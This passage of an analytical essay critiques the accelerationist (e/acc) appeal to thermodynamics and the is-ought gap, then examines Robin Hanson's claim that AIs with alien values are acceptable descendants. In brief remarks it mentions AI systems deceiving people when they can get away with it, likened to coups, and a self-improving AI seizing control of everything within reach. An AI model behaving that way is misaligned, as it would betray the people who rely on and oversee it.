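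A 2014 draft of the same paper made the stronger claim that driven systems progress over time to states better adapted to the drive. The published version says that the tendency can lead "in very different directions" depending on the system. It also concedes that anyone who knew all the reversal probabilities could just as well simulate the system in full. The equation is true, but it rarely yields predictions that people couldn't work out another way.

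### Trees, planets and the universe

The LessWrong essay *the predictive power of dissipative adaptation* accepts England's derivation and applies the equation to familiar objects, including a tree in a patch of soil. The tree's leaves catch sunlight, and the energy eventually escapes as heat. Without the tree, the light would warm the ground and the energy would still escape as heat. Dissipation therefore gives the tree almost no advantage over bare soil, while the tree is further from equilibrium and takes many more steps to build.

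Whole planets can also turn sunlight into heat without life. Lifeless Mercury is much smaller than the Earth but much closer to the Sun, so it receives roughly the same total sunlight. A forest absorbs somewhat more light than pale sand, but so does fresh asphalt.

The equation doesn't cover the universe as a whole. It applies only to systems driven by work from outside, and as far as anyone knows, nothing outside the universe supplies any. A system with no drive runs down to equilibrium, though things in it may grow briefly first. England made this point about his own bacteria, which he treated as sealed in a container with their food. He wrote that after long enough they will have outgrown the container, starved and disintegrated.

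### Simulations and experiments

Kachman, Owen and England reported a clear success in *Self-Organized Resonance during Search of a Diverse Chemical Space*. They simulated particles that moved at random and formed and broke bonds while a periodic force pushed on them. Over time the particles formed structures that resonated at the frequency of the force. These structures absorbed more work, which helped to stabilise them. Perunov and colleagues also point to a laboratory result in which silver nanorods assembled under coloured light and came to resonate with that colour.

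Both results fit the equation, but so would the opposite outcome, in which a structure ends up absorbing less energy, as the broken wine glass does. This makes the hypothesis hard to test rigorously.

Physicists have since extended the idea to quantum systems. *Quantum dissipative adaptation* (2021) models a system with one excited state and two states of nearly equal low energy, and finds that the system ends up in the state it reaches by absorbing the most work and releasing it as heat. *Energetics of self-organization in a dissipative two-site quantum system* (2025) finds a similar relation in a system driven by single pulses of light, and cites experimental confirmation of the classical version in self-organising biomolecules. *Dissipative adaptation in a driven spin-boson model within the path-integral formalism* (2026) again lists energy, kinetics and absorbed work as separate influences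 on the outcome, and says that absorbed work *can* dominate. These models have only a handful of states and don't include reproduction or competition.

*Steering Active-Colloid Assembly by Biasing Dissipation* (2026) is the most direct test of whether matter favours structures that dissipate more energy. It simulates microscopic self-propelled particles that can form clusters of three, which dissipate little, or stripes, which dissipate a lot. The researchers biased the simulation towards more or less dissipation by repeatedly copying runs of the preferred kind and discarding others. Stripes predominated when the bias favoured more dissipation, and clusters when it favoured less. With no bias, the particles formed both. If physics generally favoured the structure that dissipates more, the researchers would not have needed a bias to make stripes predominate.

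In fuelled chemistry, dissipation looks more like a necessary loss. *Thermodynamics of large-scale chemical reaction networks* (2025) models molecules that join in pairs after a fuel activates them. The fuel produces far more pairs than would exist at equilibrium, but keeping them requires dissipating energy. A chemist would welcome a way to make the same pairs with less dissipation.

In 2021, England himself and a group of roboticists proposed a different rule, called low rattling. Under this rule, driven systems tend to settle into arrangements where the drive jostles them least erratically. The team tested it on small robots that flapped their arms and shoved each other around inside a ring, and the robots settled into orderly, repeating patterns of movement. *Emergent order from mixed chaos at low temperature* (2025) continues this work in simulations. Low rattling concerns the randomness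 of the motion, so a system can satisfy it without absorbing an unusual amount of energy.

### Maximum entropy production

The principle of maximum entropy production, a hypothesis older than England's, is much closer to what the *Notes* assert. Under this principle, a system far from equilibrium settles into whichever available state produces entropy fastest. Unlike dissipative adaptation, it concerns the rate of entropy production in the final state, and Perunov and colleagues distinguish their result from it.

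The principle had its most striking success in climate science. *The climate system and the second law of thermodynamics* (2021) recounts how researchers used it to predict temperatures and cloud cover around the world surprisingly well. These early models dealt with heat moving sideways, from the tropics to the poles. The principle appears to fail for heat moving upwards through the atmosphere, which accounts for the vast majority of the Earth's entropy production. It also can't account for past climates or future warming.

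*On Principles of Emergent Organization* (2023) gives a simpler counterexample, heat flowing along a metal rod. Suppose one end is at 300 kelvin and the other at 600, and the rod conducts equally well at every temperature. The middle settles at 450. The temperature pattern that minimises total entropy production would put the middle at about 424, and no pattern maximises it, since a more jagged one always produces more. The rod therefore neither minimises nor maximises entropy production. The review remarks that people still cite such principles despite clear and numerous counterexamples.

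Some researchers still defend the maximum entropy production principle. *Maximum Entropy Production Principle of Thermodynamics* (2025) applies it to the birth and early evolution of life, and *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (2026) calls it a law in its title. It may well be a useful rule for certain systems, but nobody can reliably say in advance which ones. Since it doesn't hold even for a metal rod, a civilisation is a poor candidate.

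### From replicators to markets

Even if the physics did favour replicators, the founders would still need to show that replicators lead to intelligence, and that intelligence leads to firms and capitalism. They write that higher forms of intelligence will be "naturally statistically favored" because they are better at finding resources.

Selection for fast copying can make replicators simpler rather than more intelligent. In 1967 Sol Spiegelman's group put RNA from a virus into test tubes with everything it needed to replicate, and repeatedly moved a sample of the fastest copies to a fresh tube. After 74 transfers the RNA had lost 83 per cent of its length. It no longer needed the genes for infecting bacteria, and shorter strands copied faster.

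Intelligence also requires a lot of energy. A human brain uses about a fifth of the body's power, and its benefits outweigh that energy use only where there are patterns worth detecting and something useful to do about them. Bacteria have flourished for more than three billion years without brains. Perunov and colleagues observe in their draft that blue whales and plankton both thrive in the same ocean, and that it makes no sense to ask which is fitter. The founders need some reason to think that evolution tends towards organisms like the whale, and the equations don't provide one.

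The step to firms is an analogy. Companies compete and the less successful ones close, but a company succeeds by selling things for more than they cost, and energy is one of the costs. An LED bulb gives the same light as an old 60-watt bulb for around 9 watts, and it has largely taken over the market. Government bans on the old bulbs sped this up, though customers also liked the lower bills. Humanity's total energy use has still kept rising, because people find new uses for cheap energy. Those uses depend on what people want and can afford, and Crooks's theorem includes neither.

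Success at one level can also ruin the level above. Cancer cells take in more sugar than their neighbours and multiply faster, until they kill the body that feeds them. The founders' "meta-organisms" could do the same to a civilisation. Whether competition among firms helps a civilisation depends on laws, prices and who bears the damage, which economists have to study directly.

### The premise as a claim about selection

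The founders could give up the exponential claim and argue from natural selection instead. Where there is unused energy and things copy themselves with slight variations, the variants that use the energy better will usually become more common. Perunov and colleagues' model of two competing replicators behaves this way. Among outcomes with roughly the same total population, those in which the faster copier has taken over are by far the most likely, and they have also produced the most entropy. The researchers admit that everybody knew the faster copier would win, but the example connects reproduction, energy use and likelihood in the way the founders want.

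Selection for speed can also produce unexpected order. In models of the enzymes that copy DNA, a mistake stalls the copying, so selection for speed alone leads to enzymes that correct errors.

On this argument, intelligence matters because it gives access to energy that nothing else can reach. Humans mine coal from a kilometre underground and build nuclear reactors, which no other species has done. Most of the Sun's light misses every planet, and only a technological species could build collectors to capture it. If such a species spread to other stars, its descendants might use far more energy than any lineage that stayed around its original star. The argument is respectable and requires no new physics.

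An abstract in astrobiology.com's listing on the *Origin & Evolution of Life* goes further. It claims a mathematical proof that copying from a template, as DNA does, lets dissipation grow even faster than exponentially, because the copies keep improving. It concludes that physics favours heredity. But growth of this kind never lasts. Real bacteria run out of food on the first day. According to the LessWrong essay, if *E. coli* kept doubling every 20 minutes, they would match the entropy of all the stars in about three days, by which time they would weigh about as much as all the ordinary matter in the observable universe.

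It is reasonable to expect effective users of energy to spread through selection, provided that replicators already exist, energy is available, and the variants that capture more of it do not destroy what they depend on. These users of energy may be intelligent, but they may also be short strands of RNA. In some four billion years of life on Earth, only one species has built a power station, and a single case is very weak evidence of how often evolution produces such a species.

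## From what the universe favours to what people ought to do

Suppose the e/acc founders were right about the physics, and futures in which matter captures more free energy were exponentially more likely. Someone who learned this would know more about the future, but would still have to decide whether to help bring such a future about, resist it or ignore it.

The founders think the physics settles that question too. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* they describe e/acc as having faith in the process of adaptation and trying to hasten its limit, the "technocapital singularity". As a list of steps, their reasoning runs roughly like this:

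1. Futures in which matter captures and uses up more free energy are more probable.
2. Larger and more intelligent civilisations capture and use up more free energy.
3. So the universe favours futures with larger and more intelligent civilisations.
4. People can speed up or slow down the growth of such civilisations.
5. So people ought to speed it up.

In step 3, "favours" can only mean "makes more probable", as a loaded die favours sixes. Nobody thinks the die's owner has a duty to roll sixes. To reach step 5, the founders need the unstated premise that people ought to promote whatever the universe makes more probable. Their phrase "will of the universe" makes the omission easy to miss because it suggests something people can obey or defy, although the founders explain it as a thermodynamic bias, which nobody can disobey.

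### Hume's gap and the doctor

The Scottish philosopher David Hume described this kind of slip in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He complained that writers on morals reason for a while about what is the case and then suddenly start saying what ought to be. He said that "ought" expresses something new, and that a writer who brings it in should explain where it came from. Philosophers call this the is-ought gap, meaning that no statement of what ought to be follows from statements of fact alone.

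As a strict rule of logic, this has some odd exceptions. In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior pointed out that if tea-drinking is common in England, it follows that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot. The inference is valid because the first half of the conclusion repeats the premise. It would be just as valid if the second half were "all New Zealanders play the trombone", so it gives no guidance about whether to shoot anyone. Prior's example therefore doesn't help the founders, who want to guide what people do.

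They could add the missing premise openly. That would make the argument valid, but the premise would be open to counterexamples. A reader gave one in a comment under the *Notes*. Someone's middle-aged mother has cancer, and her doctor could treat it but declines. He says the universe wills that she die and that the nitrogen, carbon and phosphorus in her body feed younger living things. He may be right about how those nutrients are recycled, but he should still treat her.

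An accelerationist could object that the doctor has misread the physics. The process favours life and growth, the woman is alive, and hospitals use a lot of energy, so he ought to treat her. That conclusion is right, but the reason for it is troubling. Suppose she is 85 and will never work again, and the money for her drugs could instead buy servers that would run long after her death. If capturing energy is the standard, the doctor should buy the servers. Anyone who thinks he should still treat her is relying on some other value.

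A more modest premise would be that people should promote what the universe favours whenever the result is good. Few would object to that, but then the reason to act would be that the result is good, and the argument would not need thermodynamics.

### Huxley and Moore

Herbert Spencer, the Victorian philosopher who coined "survival of the fittest", based a system of ethics on evolution, and the replies to him apply to e/acc with little change. The biologist T. H. Huxley, a leading public defender of Darwin, gave one in "Evolution and Ethics", an 1893 Oxford lecture. He accepted that moral feelings had evolved, but pointed out that immoral ones had too. "The thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist," he said. Evolution might explain why people call some things good and others evil, but it gives them no new reason to prefer the good.

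Huxley also distrusted the word "fittest", because it sounds like "best". Which organisms are fittest depends on their surroundings. If the climate cooled enough, he said, the fittest plants might be only lichens, diatoms and the microscopic organisms that turn snow red. He concluded that society makes moral progress by fighting the "cosmic process", his name for the struggle that produced living things. In an introduction he added the next year, he compared civilisation to a garden that reverts to weeds when the gardener stops working.

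Huxley himself noticed a weakness in this argument: gardeners evolved too, so gardens are as natural as weeds. But this doesn't help accelerationists much, because if everything people do belongs to the cosmic process, so do AI regulations and the campaigns for them, and "follow the universe" rules nothing out.

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore objected to defining goodness in terms of evolution. If "good" meant "more evolved", asking "this is more evolved, but is it good?" would be as pointless as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried. The question does have a point, so Moore inferred that the two terms mean different things. He called defining good as some natural property the "naturalistic fallacy". (He wasn't certain that Spencer had committed it, because Spencer also seemed to measure goodness by pleasure.) It is just as sensible to ask, "This civilisation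 captures more free energy, but is it good?"

Later philosophers avoided Moore's objection by pointing out that two terms can differ in meaning and still refer to the same thing. People could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, and it turned out to be. Chemists accepted this identity because it explained things, such as why an electric current splits water into two volumes of hydrogen for each volume of oxygen. Goodness might likewise turn out to be growth, but an accelerationist would have to show that growth explains what people already recognise as good and bad, including why it is wrong to torment a prisoner even when kindness would use no more energy.

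### Carlsmith on siding with strength

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's essay *When "yang" goes wrong* (2024) is about the wish to control the future. "Yang" is his word for active power, as opposed to receptive "yin". He writes mostly about people who fear AI and want humans to have the power instead, but he also discusses e/acc and accelerationists who side with power wherever it leads. He sums up their mistake as "might made it is, therefore it was ought".

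Carlsmith asks whether strength would still be good if the strong ran prison camps, or if the winner were a self-replicating grey goo that ate your mother. He notes that, when asked what they would say if the Nazis were strong, casual admirers of Land tend to answer that the Nazis won't be. This prediction doesn't answer the question, which was what they would think if it proved false. Someone who answers that strength would then be bad already judges strength by another standard, and has only been predicting that strength will meet it.

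He thinks very few accelerationists worship strength. Many believe that growth usually does good, or that free markets will produce a lot of conscious flourishing without wiping people out. Those are forecasts about consequences, which people can debate with evidence. But he reads Verdon as taking guidance from physics, and quotes him describing life as a fire that seeks out free energy in a universe that "wants" to produce more entropy.

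Carlsmith adds that anyone who wants to side with whatever wins out in physics is wrong to choose growing complexity, because it doesn't last. The universe of the far future would be empty and featureless, and about the only minds in it would be Boltzmann brains, which form by chance from random fluctuations and vanish almost at once. If the final state shows what the universe favours, and people ought to promote what it favours, they should be working towards emptiness. A defender could answer that the period of growth matters more than the end, just as nobody judges a concert by the silence afterwards. That is a good answer, but it no longer takes the universe as a guide. The same laws produce both the growth and the decay, so the defender must have some other reason for preferring the growth.

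Carlsmith's last objection is that physics needs "literally zero of your help". This seems decisive for entropy, which will rise whatever people do. It is weaker for civilisation, because the founders claim only a bias towards it, and people might raise the chance of a galactic civilisation from, say, 90 per cent to 95. But they would need a reason to want that increase, and the fact that the outcome is already likely isn't one. Similarly, the fact that a disease kills 90 per cent of the people who catch it is no reason to help it kill the rest.

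Compact's *The Dialectic of Dark Enlightenment* makes a related complaint, that accelerationists give history a goal in advance and then use the goal to justify whatever led to it. Nick Land might well agree, at least about e/acc. According to Infobae's *Nick Land, filósofo inglés* (2026), he uses the word "theology" for any system that tries to persuade people that the universe has a comforting order, a morality or a higher purpose, and he thinks the search for truth is a war against it. The belief that the universe has a will worth following seems to fit that definition. Land's own thinking may be theological too. In 1993 he described the history of capitalism as an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligence, which d'Ancona, in *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*, calls a technological version of Providence.

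### Growth as a basic preference

An accelerationist could give up the missing premise and say, "I want there to be more intelligence." The founders come close to this in one line of the *Notes*, which says that "if one seeks to increase the amount of intelligence in the universe", staying attached to the human form would be counterproductive. This is conditional advice, like "if you want to catch the train, leave now". Hume would have had no objection, because he thought that reasons for action always start from something a person wants. The accelerationist can then use physics to help work out how to get more intelligence.

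An accelerationist who merely prefers growth gives up any claim that other people are mistaken. The founders can then no longer liken attachment to the human form to Earth-centred astronomy, because astronomers had evidence against that, such as the phases of Venus. No observation could show a mother that she should care more about the total quantity of intelligence than about her children. The accelerationist also has to explain why people who don't share the preference should share the risks. *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* describes a tradition of "up wing" thought in which technology is supposed to carry people past disputes about values. But a preference for growth is itself a position in those disputes.

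Successors may also not share this preference. They might build a comfortable civilisation around one star and decide that it was big enough. An accelerationist devoted to growth would have to call that decision a failure, even though true neutrality about successors' values would require accepting it.

### Order as good in itself

Other writers claim that order, complexity or the proper use of energy is good in itself, whether or not anyone wants it. This claim also avoids the gap, because it starts from a value. Moore himself believed in goods of this kind. In *Principia Ethica* he imagined two worlds that nobody would ever see, one beautiful and one a heap of filth, and thought it better for the beautiful one to exist.

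The German chemist Wilhelm Ostwald, who won the Nobel Prize in 1909, believed that energy was the basis of everything in nature and tried to extend the idea to ethics. In 1912 he published his "energetic imperative", which was to put energy to use rather than waste it. Usable energy is limited and people can't get it back once they have used it, so he counted both war and the effort of translating between languages as waste. The sociologist Max Weber had already complained in 1909 that Ostwald was passing off a chemist's value judgements as science.

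Energy is wasted only relative to some purpose, and Ostwald's rule left him free to change his mind. In October 1914 he signed a manifesto in which 93 German intellectuals defended their country's conduct in the First World War. He and e/acc's founders both start from the second law of thermodynamics but reach almost opposite conclusions, since he recommends using energy sparingly and they praise consuming it faster.

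In *The Beginning and the End*, Clément Vidal starts with thermodynamical values and moves on to evolutionary and developmental ones. He is unimpressed by Moore's charge, and one of his headings is "The Fallacious Naturalistic Fallacy". He acknowledges that his work contains speculation. He calls a speculation philosophical if it extrapolates from both scientific knowledge and philosophical principles, and in ethics the principles would have to supply the values. Among his evolutionary values he lists trade-offs between egoism and altruism, stability and adaptability, and competition and cooperation. Successful species sit at many points on each of these scales, so nobody can learn from evolution which point to aim for.

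In *How to Solve Moral Conundrums with Computability Theory*, Baek (2018) defines the good as uncomputability. A problem is uncomputable if no program can solve every case of it, such as the problem of telling whether programs will ever stop. Baek thinks people are uncomputable, and therefore have free will, because they can examine their own thoughts, much as a program can take its own text as input. A good action is a free one, which Baek models as an "arbitrary" program. A bad action treats a free person as computable, as when a racist reduces someone to a fixed stereotype.

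Baek also argues that people can recognise bad actions but can never establish that a good action is good. Saving a drowning child seems an obvious counterexample, but Baek replies that the rescuer prevents a harm rather than conferring a benefit. The proof relies on Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can correctly sort all other programs by what they compute. The conclusion doesn't follow, because the theorem rules out only a single method that works for every program. People can often work out what a particular program does, such as one that just prints 5 and stops.

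Another problem with the definition is that Baek, in a footnote, equates each instance of free agency, under certain assumptions, with the production of one bit of information. A machine that tosses coins produces a bit with every toss, but few people would want to fill the galaxy with such machines. Baek also describes uncomputability as "rational agency, and freedom", which is a far more attractive value. But valuing freedom fits poorly with indifference to human extinction, because killing people ends their freedom.

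The philosopher Luciano Floridi considers entropy an evil, but he uses the word to mean any destruction or corruption of informational entities, not the quantity physicists measure. He counts everything that exists as an informational entity with at least some minimal worth. In *The Ethics of Information* (2013), he says that people should not cause entropy, should prevent and remove it, and should help informational entities flourish. Under these principles, wiping out humanity is a wrong that would need an enormous justification, though an accelerationist might welcome an ethics that extends so far beyond biology.

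Anyone who values order for its own sake has to decide whether order matters when nobody experiences it. If it does, a galaxy of crystals might be better than a planet full of people. Otherwise, experience is at least part of what matters, and more order is not always an improvement. By 1912 Moore had come closer to the second view, holding that nothing could be good in itself unless it contained both some feeling and some other form of consciousness.

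### Land and the will to think

Many AI theorists believe that a mind at any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal, so a highly intelligent machine might devote itself to making paperclips. Land argued against this on his blog in the 2010s. He reasoned that greater intelligence makes almost any goal easier to reach, so a mind whose goal is to improve itself should outcompete one that diverts effort to paperclips or human happiness. He called this drive to self-improvement the will-to-think. He regarded human-centred values as the local habits of one species, with no special authority for judging what comes after it.

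The prediction is weaker than it looks. A paperclip-maker could spend a thousand years only improving itself, take control of everything within reach, and then start making paperclips once no rival was left to exploit the distraction. The idea's scope is also doubtful. In a Metafilter discussion, *To "accelerate the process"*, one reader objects to the claim that capitalism has its own will-to-think, arguing that capitalism is a loose set of descriptions rather than a thing.

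If the prediction is right, Land's argument against human values applies equally to his own values. He gives human attachments no special standing because they are the product of one species' history. But a drive towards more intelligence is the product of competition, so by the same reasoning it has no special standing either. Carlsmith suggests reading one of Land's posts as outright nihilism. That would make Land's dismissal of human values consistent, but it would leave him no basis for claiming that people ought to make way for machines.

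Vincent Lê, a philosopher who has written a book on Land, thinks Land did have a positive commitment. His Aeon essay *The no-human future* (2026) traces Land's move from the radical left to the far right to a single motive. Land wanted to attack human narcissism, the habit of treating reality as if it revolved around people. Around 1988 he thought a revolt against capitalism was the best way to do that. By 1993 he had decided that capitalism would do it better, because it seemed likely to produce a superintelligence that would expose human intelligence as accidental and limited.

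Science and Culture quotes a later passage of the essay, in which Lê writes that Land finds a future without humans joyous. In this reading, Land is committed to "an absolute — if inhuman — knowing of the real", and the most people can do for it is get out of the way.

If Lê is right, Land does not need to derive values from facts about the universe, because he starts from the conviction that knowing reality undistorted matters more than human survival. That value is recognisable, though extremely demanding, and it is hard to see why it would require extinction. Copernicus and Darwin badly damaged human self-importance, and people survived and learned from their discoveries. If humans died out, any further knowledge of reality would depend on machines.

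Reza Negarestani, a philosopher who also wants thought to outgrow its human starting point, doubts that more capable machines will necessarily reason about what they are doing. In TripleAmpersand's *A Darkness unto Itself* (2026), he argues that a system can act and rebuild itself without ever justifying, criticising or revising its commitments in the light of reasons, and he thinks contemporary AI shows that this can happen. This creates a problem for Land, because a successor that did weigh reasons might decide that endless self-improvement was pointless, while one that couldn't weigh them would be a poor authority on what matters. Negarestani's earlier *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (TripleAmpersand, 2025) defends his deliberate rudeness towards Land and his followers, arguing that politeness is complicity when a position makes itself immune to reasons.

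Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) describes a similar deference among people who embrace acceleration. They leave the question of what is worth doing to a future superintelligence, which they assume will be a moral agent with its own answer. Until one exists, they are acting on a guess about its answer.

### Hanson on evolved morality

In *Prefer Evolved To Folk Morality*, Hanson (2026) asks what morality is. He observes that individuals may have good reasons to indulge in astrology but policy researchers shouldn't build on it, and he puts ordinary moral belief in the same category. What he calls folk morality holds that stable general rules apply to everyone everywhere, that people should try hard to obey them even where their society doesn't reward doing so, and that moral truth gradually comes to light, so that our ancestors were more wrong than we are.

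Hanson thinks experts should know better because real morality is evolved. Culture can evolve only if moral rules differ between societies and change over time, so that selection can favour the adaptive ones, meaning those that tend to survive and spread. Selection also works against people who obey rules more than their society rewards. People are built to accept the morals they are taught and those of their elites, and they can't offer evidence for these morals that would convince an outsider. Morals also keep varying, often at random, rather than converging. Hanson thinks this process has now broken down, so that morals change faster and drift into maladaptive forms. He concludes that experts who advise on the problem should keep in mind that morality is evolved.

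Much of this is plausible as an explanation of why people hold their moral beliefs. Whether any of those beliefs are true is a separate question, and a commenter under the post points out that the analysis depends on the answer. The comparison with astrology is also a little hasty, because astrologers make predictions that fail, while it is much less clear what observation would refute "torture is wrong". Hanson's better evidence is that moral beliefs don't converge. But if he is right that there are no moral truths, then "societies ought to be adaptive" isn't one either.

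A norm of enslaving the neighbours could be highly adaptive, so calling a norm "broken" or "maladaptive" is not in itself a moral criticism, though it sounds like one. In *More Fatal Conceits*, Hanson spots this difficulty in the economist Friedrich Hayek's defence of capitalism as a product of cultural evolution. Hanson observes that cultural evolution also seems to have made socialism popular, and asks why Hayek should call that a mistake. He finds that Hayek is relying on economics. If people moved far enough from capitalism, civilisation would fall, with a great deal of death and suffering, and that would be bad mostly because suffering is bad.

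Hanson is cagey about what he relies on. In *The Past And Future Of Good And Evil* he puts "good" and "evil" in scare quotes and explains that they are social concepts that may not guide his choices. He is more forthcoming in *Overcoming Sincere Prestige Bias*, where he says that adaptation need not be people's only value, but that no value lasts long unless it belongs to a package that is fairly adaptive as a whole. He compares this to having an hour to pack one suitcase before an invading army reaches the city. What you pack matters, but packing and leaving soon matters even more.

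This is a much better argument than an appeal to evolution's authority, and it doesn't derive an ought from an is. It applies to people who already value something and want it to last, which is nearly everybody. But it isn't neutral about what successors value. The person with the suitcase is hurrying to save what she cares about, and she fails if her descendants keep none of it, even if they flourish for a billion years.

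## Robin Hanson's argument from past changes in human values

Hanson expects the woman with the suitcase to lose much of what she packs. Her descendants will probably come to value other things, whether or not anyone builds AI, because descendants always have. He made this case in his 2012 comment on machine intelligence and has returned to it several times since. Put together from those writings, the argument goes like this:

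1. Human cultures are plastic, and people who grow up in different ones come to want very different things.
2. Values have changed throughout history, roughly as fast as technology and the economy.
3. Technology and the economy will soon change much faster.
4. So even if nobody builds AI, our descendants will soon have values very unlike ours.
5. AIs inherit our culture, so they are our descendants too.
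6. So AIs with strange values are no more alarming than human descendants with strange values, whom people have always accepted.

In 2012 Hanson argued that because lifespans have stayed the same or grown while change has sped up, people now share more of their lives with younger, more powerful people whose values they dislike. In 2023 he forecast that technology and the economy will change more than fifty times faster within a century or so. In *AI is Acceleration* (2026), he treats most worries about AI as worries about the future in general. He observes that descendants have usually won their conflicts with their ancestors, who still made great sacrifices to help them prosper. *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk* quotes him comparing fear of AI to the fear of admitting too many immigrants, or of letting the young question tradition too freely.

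Only the last step bears on what people may do, and it permits replacement without calling it good.

### How far values have changed

Some values can change almost completely within a lifetime. The share of Americans who told Gallup they approved of marriage between Black and white people rose from 4 per cent in 1958 to 94 per cent in 2021. The share who would vote for a qualified woman as president rose from 33 per cent in 1937 to 94 per cent in 2019. Slavery was lawful in much of the world for most of recorded history, and the last country to abolish it, Mauritania, did so in 1981.

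The claim that values change about as fast as the economy is harder to support. American support for the death penalty was 59 per cent in 1936, 80 per cent in 1994 and 53 per cent in 2024, so it was close to where it began after nearly ninety years of economic growth. The criminologist Manuel Eisner estimates that England's homicide rate fell from about 23 per 100,000 people a year in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries to under 2 in the eighteenth. If that reflects a change in how people valued life and honour, most of the change happened before the Industrial Revolution, when the economy grew very slowly.

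In 2000, Ronald Inglehart and Wayne Baker compared surveys from 65 societies and found that economic development tends to go with a move away from traditional values. But societies with a Protestant, Orthodox or Confucian past still differed in ways that wealth didn't explain. And for most of the 100,000 years Hanson has in mind, nobody left any record of what people cared about.

Katja Grace, an AI researcher who debated Hanson in 2023, doubted that the deepest human values had changed much. The game designer Frank Lantz condensed and paraphrased their conversation, along with two others, in *Tales from the Drift Wars*. In his version, Grace separates instrumental values, which are means to something else, from core values such as experiencing happiness. She wouldn't mind if her taste for broccoli changed, but she would mind if she stopped wanting to eat food she likes. Hanson replies that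 ancient people didn't care much about happiness compared to us.

That reply is doubtful. Aristotle reported in the fourth century BC that nearly everyone called happiness the highest good but disagreed about what it was. His word, *eudaimonia*, is closer to living well than to feeling cheerful. There is also evidence that cultures share some core moral values. In 2019 the anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues searched records of 60 societies for seven kinds of cooperative behaviour, such as helping relatives, returning favours and respecting other people's property. Of the 962 moral judgements they found of such behaviour, 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where stealing openly could earn admiration as a show of dominance.

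Hanson's better reply is that people can't tell which of their values are core. They don't know, for example, whether they want profits in order to be liked or the reverse. Someone who loves a hip-hop song might accept losing it if hip hop survives, losing hip hop if there is still music, and losing music if people enjoy something equally difficult and expressive. Hanson sees no principled place to stop. But some futures lie well beyond any stopping point a person might choose. Grace imagines one in which nothing happens except that a number in a ledger gets bigger. She is pretty sure it would leave out whatever she cares about, though she can't say exactly what that is.

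Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, told Hanson that most ancient Greeks or Egyptians would get over the shock of the modern world and see a lot of good in it. He thinks they would even come to accept the abolition of slavery. Hanson answered that they would be upset that we have dropped their gods, talk back to authority, are more promiscuous, and care more about romance than family duty. Mowshowitz replied that much ancient worship was a practical exchange, so a devotee of Apollo who learned that Apollo did nothing for him might be fine with stopping.

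Carlsmith also suspects that Hanson overestimates how horrified the ancients would be. If a good argument could have persuaded Aristotle that slavery is wrong, then abolition was a gain by Aristotle's own standards, and history gives us some reason to trust change. Hanson thinks that attitudes mostly follow circumstances, not arguments. But if the Greeks would have hated our values even after careful thought, we should expect to hate our descendants' values too. Carlsmith points out that anyone who believes this and wants a good future has a reason to seek more control over human descendants, as well as over AIs. Showing that humans and AIs are alike doesn't settle whether such control would be wrong.

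Hanson's account of recent history also points to a limit on how much human values can change. In *Our Big Oops*, he suggests that farming societies pushed people towards work, religion and self-control, and that wealth is now letting them go back to the habits of foragers, such as travel, leisure and promiscuity. He describes this as a return to human nature. If so, that nature must have survived ten thousand years of farming, presumably because much of it is biological, and an AI would not have it.

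### Whether change will speed up

Hanson expects acceleration because it has happened before. According to *Our Eight Great Contests*, foragers doubled in number about every 250,000 years and farmers about every 1,000, while the industrial economy doubles about every 20. If the pattern holds, a new era could begin at any time in the next century or so, with a doubling time of roughly a month. Twelve doublings, which now take 240 years, would then take one year. If values changed by the same amount with each doubling, a person could see them change as much in a year as they have since the 1780s.

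This extrapolates from three growth rates, the first two of population and the third of economic output. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* also considers the possibility that faster growth might not bring faster changes in values, because people could use the new technology to stop their values from changing. Institutions today have to delegate work to people, whose goals often differ from the institution's. An institution staffed entirely by artificial minds could avoid this problem if its builders knew how to give those minds the intended values and keep those values from changing. The result could be lock-in, where one set of values controls the future and nobody can change it any more.

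Hanson told Mowshowitz that he finds it implausible that people will control AIs' values indefinitely. We can't judge from history whether he is right, because every institution so far has depended on people who grow old and die.

### Whether AIs are descendants

Hanson's argument applies to AI only because he defines genes broadly, counting culture as well as DNA. For example, an adopted daughter who bakes from her parents' recipes and tells their jokes has inherited a great deal from them, though none of their DNA. Hanson told Grace that ChatGPT cares about *Star Trek* versus *Star Wars* because people made it care. She replied that it can briefly pretend to care. Hanson expects its descendants to really care, and to continue people's arguments about Plato and Aristotle forever.

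Grace's answer points to the main weakness in calling AIs descendants, which is that a model, like a library, can hold a huge amount of information about what people value without valuing any of it. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* groups large models with inventions such as writing and print, which organise human culture and pass it on. If that is right, they transmit our "genes" in Hanson's sense without being our descendants. The comparison fits a chatbot better than it fits an AI agent that plans and works by itself for hours.

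In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson gives two reasons to expect AIs to behave much as people do. Companies will design them for roles that people now fill, and will test them heavily because customers and courts punish failures. He concedes that an AI may still deceive people when it can get away with it, and compares the worst failures to military coups and to managers who steal from a firm's owners. Carlsmith thinks Hanson is too quick to infer that AIs that fit into the economy will have values like ours.

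Hanson relies more on law than on shared values. Working adults could band together, kill the retired and take their savings. He says economists think people are mainly deterred from such things by the threat of punishment and disapproval, and by the fear of becoming the next target. Carlsmith doubts that laws protecting humans would keep working once AIs held most of the power. Many of the retired are also the parents of the people who would have to rob them, so affection may protect them more than Hanson allows.

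Hanson gave Mowshowitz a different argument. People who favour their own family or region help their own genes and ideas to spread, so Hanson calls such factions "fertile". He calls a faction infertile if favouring it brings no gains that accumulate, as when people favour the present generation over later ones, or people on Earth over future settlers in space. He thinks favouring biological minds over artificial ones is also infertile. Mowshowitz objected that AIs will never have our genes, and that nobody knows how to pass on our ideas to them reliably.

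Hanson's argument depends on how that objection is answered. Settlers in space would have human parents, human brains and quite possibly their families' physical features. Favouring humans over AIs would be a strange way to promote one's lineage if AIs inherited as much of what people care about as those settlers would. But if AIs inherited little of it, favouring humans would mean favouring one's descendants.

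Calling something a descendant also doesn't determine how people should treat it. A reader who reposted Hanson's 2012 comment wrote that people could call a computer virus or a nuclear weapon design their child, but this wouldn't justify treating it like one. Hanson's argument is much more convincing for emulations, or "ems", which are copies of particular human brains running on computers, because an em would start with the values of the person it came from.

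### Whether Yudkowsky and Soares prove too much

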